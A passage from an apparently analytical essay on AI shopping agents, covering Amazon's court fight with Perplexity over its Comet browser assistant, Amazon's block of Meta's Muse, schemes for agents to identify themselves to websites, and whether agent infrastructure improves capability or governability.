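One answer to the problem is that ordinary users will choose the governed route because it is cheaper. It saved about $1.45 per job in the Reflex test, which a single shopper would hardly notice. But the company that runs the agent usually pays for the tokens, and at a million such jobs a day it would save $1.45 million daily. A few large companies make this choice for all their users. Meta's Muse can browse websites, but it also connects directly to services including Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, as TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* reports.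 This is consistent with choosing the governed route to save money, although Meta may have had other reasons, such as reliability.

Someone defending the whole argument can't rely heavily on this answer, because a saving large enough to attract companies is hard to reconcile with the cost premise.

The answer also works only if a governed route exists. TechCentral.ie reports that Amazon doesn't let outside agents buy from its store at all, so Muse had no approved interface to use there at any price. And a low price won't persuade someone whose business depends on not being identified to use a governed route. The higher cost of operating a screen somewhat limits bulk abuse. At $1.48 each, 100,000 attempts would cost $148,000. But this protection is weakening, since the same number would cost $11,000 at the 11 cents per task of the cheapest of the top agents in *cua-speedrun*.

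Websites can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. Amazon has tried to do this in court and on its own pages.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop for its user. According to WSGR Data Advisor's legal briefing *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon. This is essentially the loop from the calendar example, running in the user's own browser and account.

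Amazon objected that Perplexity's Comet shopped without identifying itself. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Perplexity argues an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon argues that any outside company automating purchases must disclose this and obtain consent. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 when these failed to keep Comet out.

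In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered them "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy data it had obtained this way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

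On August 4, the Ninth Circuit overturned it. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. WSGR Data Advisor sets out the court's reasoning:

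1. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon's server to fetch a page.
2. The assistant analyzes the page that the browser displays and reports to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, and never contact Amazon's servers themselves.
4. Perplexity therefore doesn't access Amazon. The user does, with the assistant's help.
5. The assistant can't be the one with access either, because the statute covers access by a person and not by a tool, however advanced.

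The court added that the same statute carries criminal penalties, so judges should resolve doubts against liability. A ruling for Amazon could have exposed customers to prosecution. But the court limited its decision to "access" under this law and its California counterpart, and left open whether Amazon could win on other grounds, such as tort.

The appeals court let that decision stand on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon responded with an amended complaint that, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. In the latest ruling, the district court judge cut parts of the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead, as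 Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported on December 1. The ruling doesn't decide whether Perplexity did anything unlawful.

The August ruling attributes a screen agent's visit to its user, at least under the anti-hacking law. This gives Amazon a person responsible for the visit but no way to tell that an agent was involved. The ruling also affects how companies connect their agents to sites. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. An agent without a site's permission therefore currently appears legally safer operating the screen in the customer's browser than contacting the site from its maker's servers.

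### Amazon against Muse

A site can act against an agent without going to court, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On September 20, Amazon began showing Muse's users a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating its Conditions of Use. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons. According to Constantin, Amazon complains more specifically that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

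If Amazon is right that Muse doesn't identify itself, the messages show that a site can sometimes recognize an undeclared agent. But Amazon's earlier blocks against Comet didn't work. Neither case shows how many agents a site misses or how many human customers it blocks by mistake. The August ruling may protect Muse less than Comet, because the court's reasoning relied on the browser running on the user's own machine. If Muse's virtual machine runs on Meta's servers, a Meta computer contacts Amazon instead.

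Blocking agents can also protect a business. Amazon has its own shopping agents, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* describes outside agents as a threat to Amazon's advertising revenue. Perplexity makes the same accusation, saying that agents don't look at Amazon's advertisements. The appeals court wrote that the March order would have impaired consumer choice. A block limits an agent, but it stops harmless purchases that customers want as well as fraudulent ones.

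Amazon can be strict for now because few people shop through agents, and TechCentral.ie expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's sales. A small shop that got half its orders from agents would find it much harder to insist on identification. So this answer works best for large sites, and only while agents bring them few customers.

### How agents identify themselves to websites

In the simplest scheme, a website uses a file called robots.txt to name automated visitors and ask them to keep out of some or all pages. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added "ChatGPT-User", which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, to its file in 2025. The request isn't legally binding, as EMARKETER notes, and a visitor can ignore it.

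Amazon's terms also require agents to include a short piece of identifying text in each request, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The site can then log the agent separately or refuse it, but the text doesn't prove who sent the request.

Digital signatures provide better evidence. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, the company that runs an agent signs the agent's requests with a secret key, and the site checks each signature against the company's published public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from somebody holding the company's key, but not who the user is, whether she approved the purchase, or whether the agent can shop competently.

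Chan and colleagues compare binding an agent to a legal identity with the licence plate on a car, which a registry can connect to a driver. A text label or signature that names only the company is more like the manufacturer's badge. To trace an agent with only that label or signature to Ana, the shop needs the company to keep records and hand them over when there is good reason.

Companies also need reasons to identify their agents, and Amazon has given them few so far. It could list ChatGPT-User in its file because OpenAI's agent has a known name. If sites use names mainly to shut agents out, companies that identify their agents are at a disadvantage. Constantin reports that Amazon prefers to compare agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, but restaurants get orders in return. Amazon says that its own feature for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself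 and lets brands opt out. Letting brands opt out is a weaker condition than asking them first, yet Digital Trends reports that Amazon faulted Meta for not seeking permission.

Identification could therefore address the problem of agents that stay outside the infrastructure, but only if sites admit identified agents on decent terms and can recognize most unidentified ones. Neither condition clearly holds yet.

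### What a borrowed account lacks

Identity can also add capability if it leads others to deal with an agent they would otherwise turn away. For everyday purchases, an agent that uses Ana's account already has most of what it needs: her name, address, order history and saved card, and her acceptance of the shop's terms. If the shop allows agents, an agent ID wouldn't help the agent buy a kettle there.

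The account can't show how much Ana has authorized. The shop sees the same login whether she approved an order or the agent misread a page. Most shops accept that risk for an $80 order, but a supplier would probably phone her about $20,000 worth of office chairs. If the agent could prove that her company allows it to spend up to $25,000 with this supplier, nobody would need to call. Chan and colleagues suggest that identity binding could provide at least initial evidence that an agent entered a contract on a particular person's behalf. A court would still have to decide whether the contract was valid.

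Payment authority mostly lets people entrust an agent with more. With Ana's saved card, the agent can already buy anything the card allows, so a single-use card doesn't let it buy anything more. But the single-use card reduces what Ana can lose, so she may hand over shopping she used to do herself. The agent then gets more done with the same skill because Ana has better control over it. A benchmark that gives every agent its permissions at the start doesn't measure such gains.

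The gap is wider when agents deal directly with each other. Suppose Ana's agent and the supplier's agent agree on a lower price in return for a deposit. AI agents aren't legal entities, so the promise has to bind Ana's company and the supplier. A shop login doesn't help, because neither side has an account with the other. Chan and colleagues find no authentication system comparable to the one for users, either for dealings between agents or for other parties that might back an agent, such as an insurer.

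Even this task is just about possible for agents that only operate a screen. Both companies could open accounts on a marketplace that holds deposits, as strangers already do to trade with each other, and their agents could click through its pages. Agreements between agents would add the most where no marketplace exists, or where a marketplace's fees and delays would make the deal not worth making.

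A borrowed account also mixes the agent's reputation with Ana's. She may lose her account if the agent misbehaves, and she gets the credit if it handles a thousand orders without a mistake, so the agent's next user doesn't benefit from that record. Certification could give the agent its own record, provided that shops trust whoever issues the certificate.

Chan and colleagues use two comparisons to argue that this kind of trust creates new activity. Secure connections made possible an online retail market worth trillions of dollars, and identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-sharing apps. The comparisons are plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how much agents would gain, because online shopping also grew for many other reasons.

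The Muse dispute provides more direct evidence, though on a slightly different point. On pages where Amazon's block holds, Muse completes no purchases however well it operates a screen, so the reach premise fails there for lack of permission. Permission would produce a large gain, from zero to Muse's normal success rate. But Muse needed Amazon's agreement, and an agent ID wouldn't have secured it because Amazon excludes identified agents too.

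### Governability and capability for each kind of infrastructure

| Kind | Effect on capability | Effect on governability | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating access | Often substantial in success, cost or speed | Clearer records and exact limits, but mistakes spread faster | Probably capability |
| Standing with others | Small for everyday purchases, possibly large for agreements between strangers | Links actions to responsible people, if others adopt it | Depends on the task |
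| Control | Little on a given task, but people may delegate more | Direct, if the controls work | Governability |

The argument is roughly backwards for operating access. Experiments have measured capability gains from code and APIs, while the evidence on control is mostly reasoning about what a well-designed interface would allow. Adding a plain API without limits probably makes a company's agent more capable and harder to supervise.

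Standing makes an agent both more accountable and more useful, and the two gains are difficult to separate. A supplier accepts an order from Ana's agent because the agent's credential lets the supplier hold her company responsible. The added accountability is probably worth more than the added usefulness for kettles, but the chair deal may depend on the credential.

The argument fits control infrastructure best, though partly by definition, since people build approvals, logs and rollbacks to govern agents. An approval step slows each task but may increase the amount of work people hand over, as with the single-use card.

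None of the studies discussed so far measures whether infrastructure reduced harm, so how much it helps is largely unknown. Peng scored whether products offer safety controls, not whether those controls prevented anything. Zhu and Cai, whose review covers work up to August 31, 2026, conclude that researchers have documented the growth in what agents can operate more convincingly than they have documented agents' authorization or recovery. Where researchers did evaluate safeguards, they often used environments they could reset. Such a test can show that a rollback command runs, but not whether Ana gets her $600 back or what happens after a customer has acted on a mistaken email.

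A useful measurement would also have to count how much agents do:

```
total harm = number of actions
             × share that go wrong
             × average loss after correction
```

Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases a month by operating a screen, 2 percent go wrong, and each mistake costs $50 after returns, for a total loss of $1,000. A new interface with good limits and logs halves both the error rate and the loss per mistake, so the average loss per purchase falls by 75 percent. But the interface is also cheap and fast, so people now have agents make 10,000 purchases a month. One hundred of them go wrong at $25 each, and the total loss rises to $2,500.
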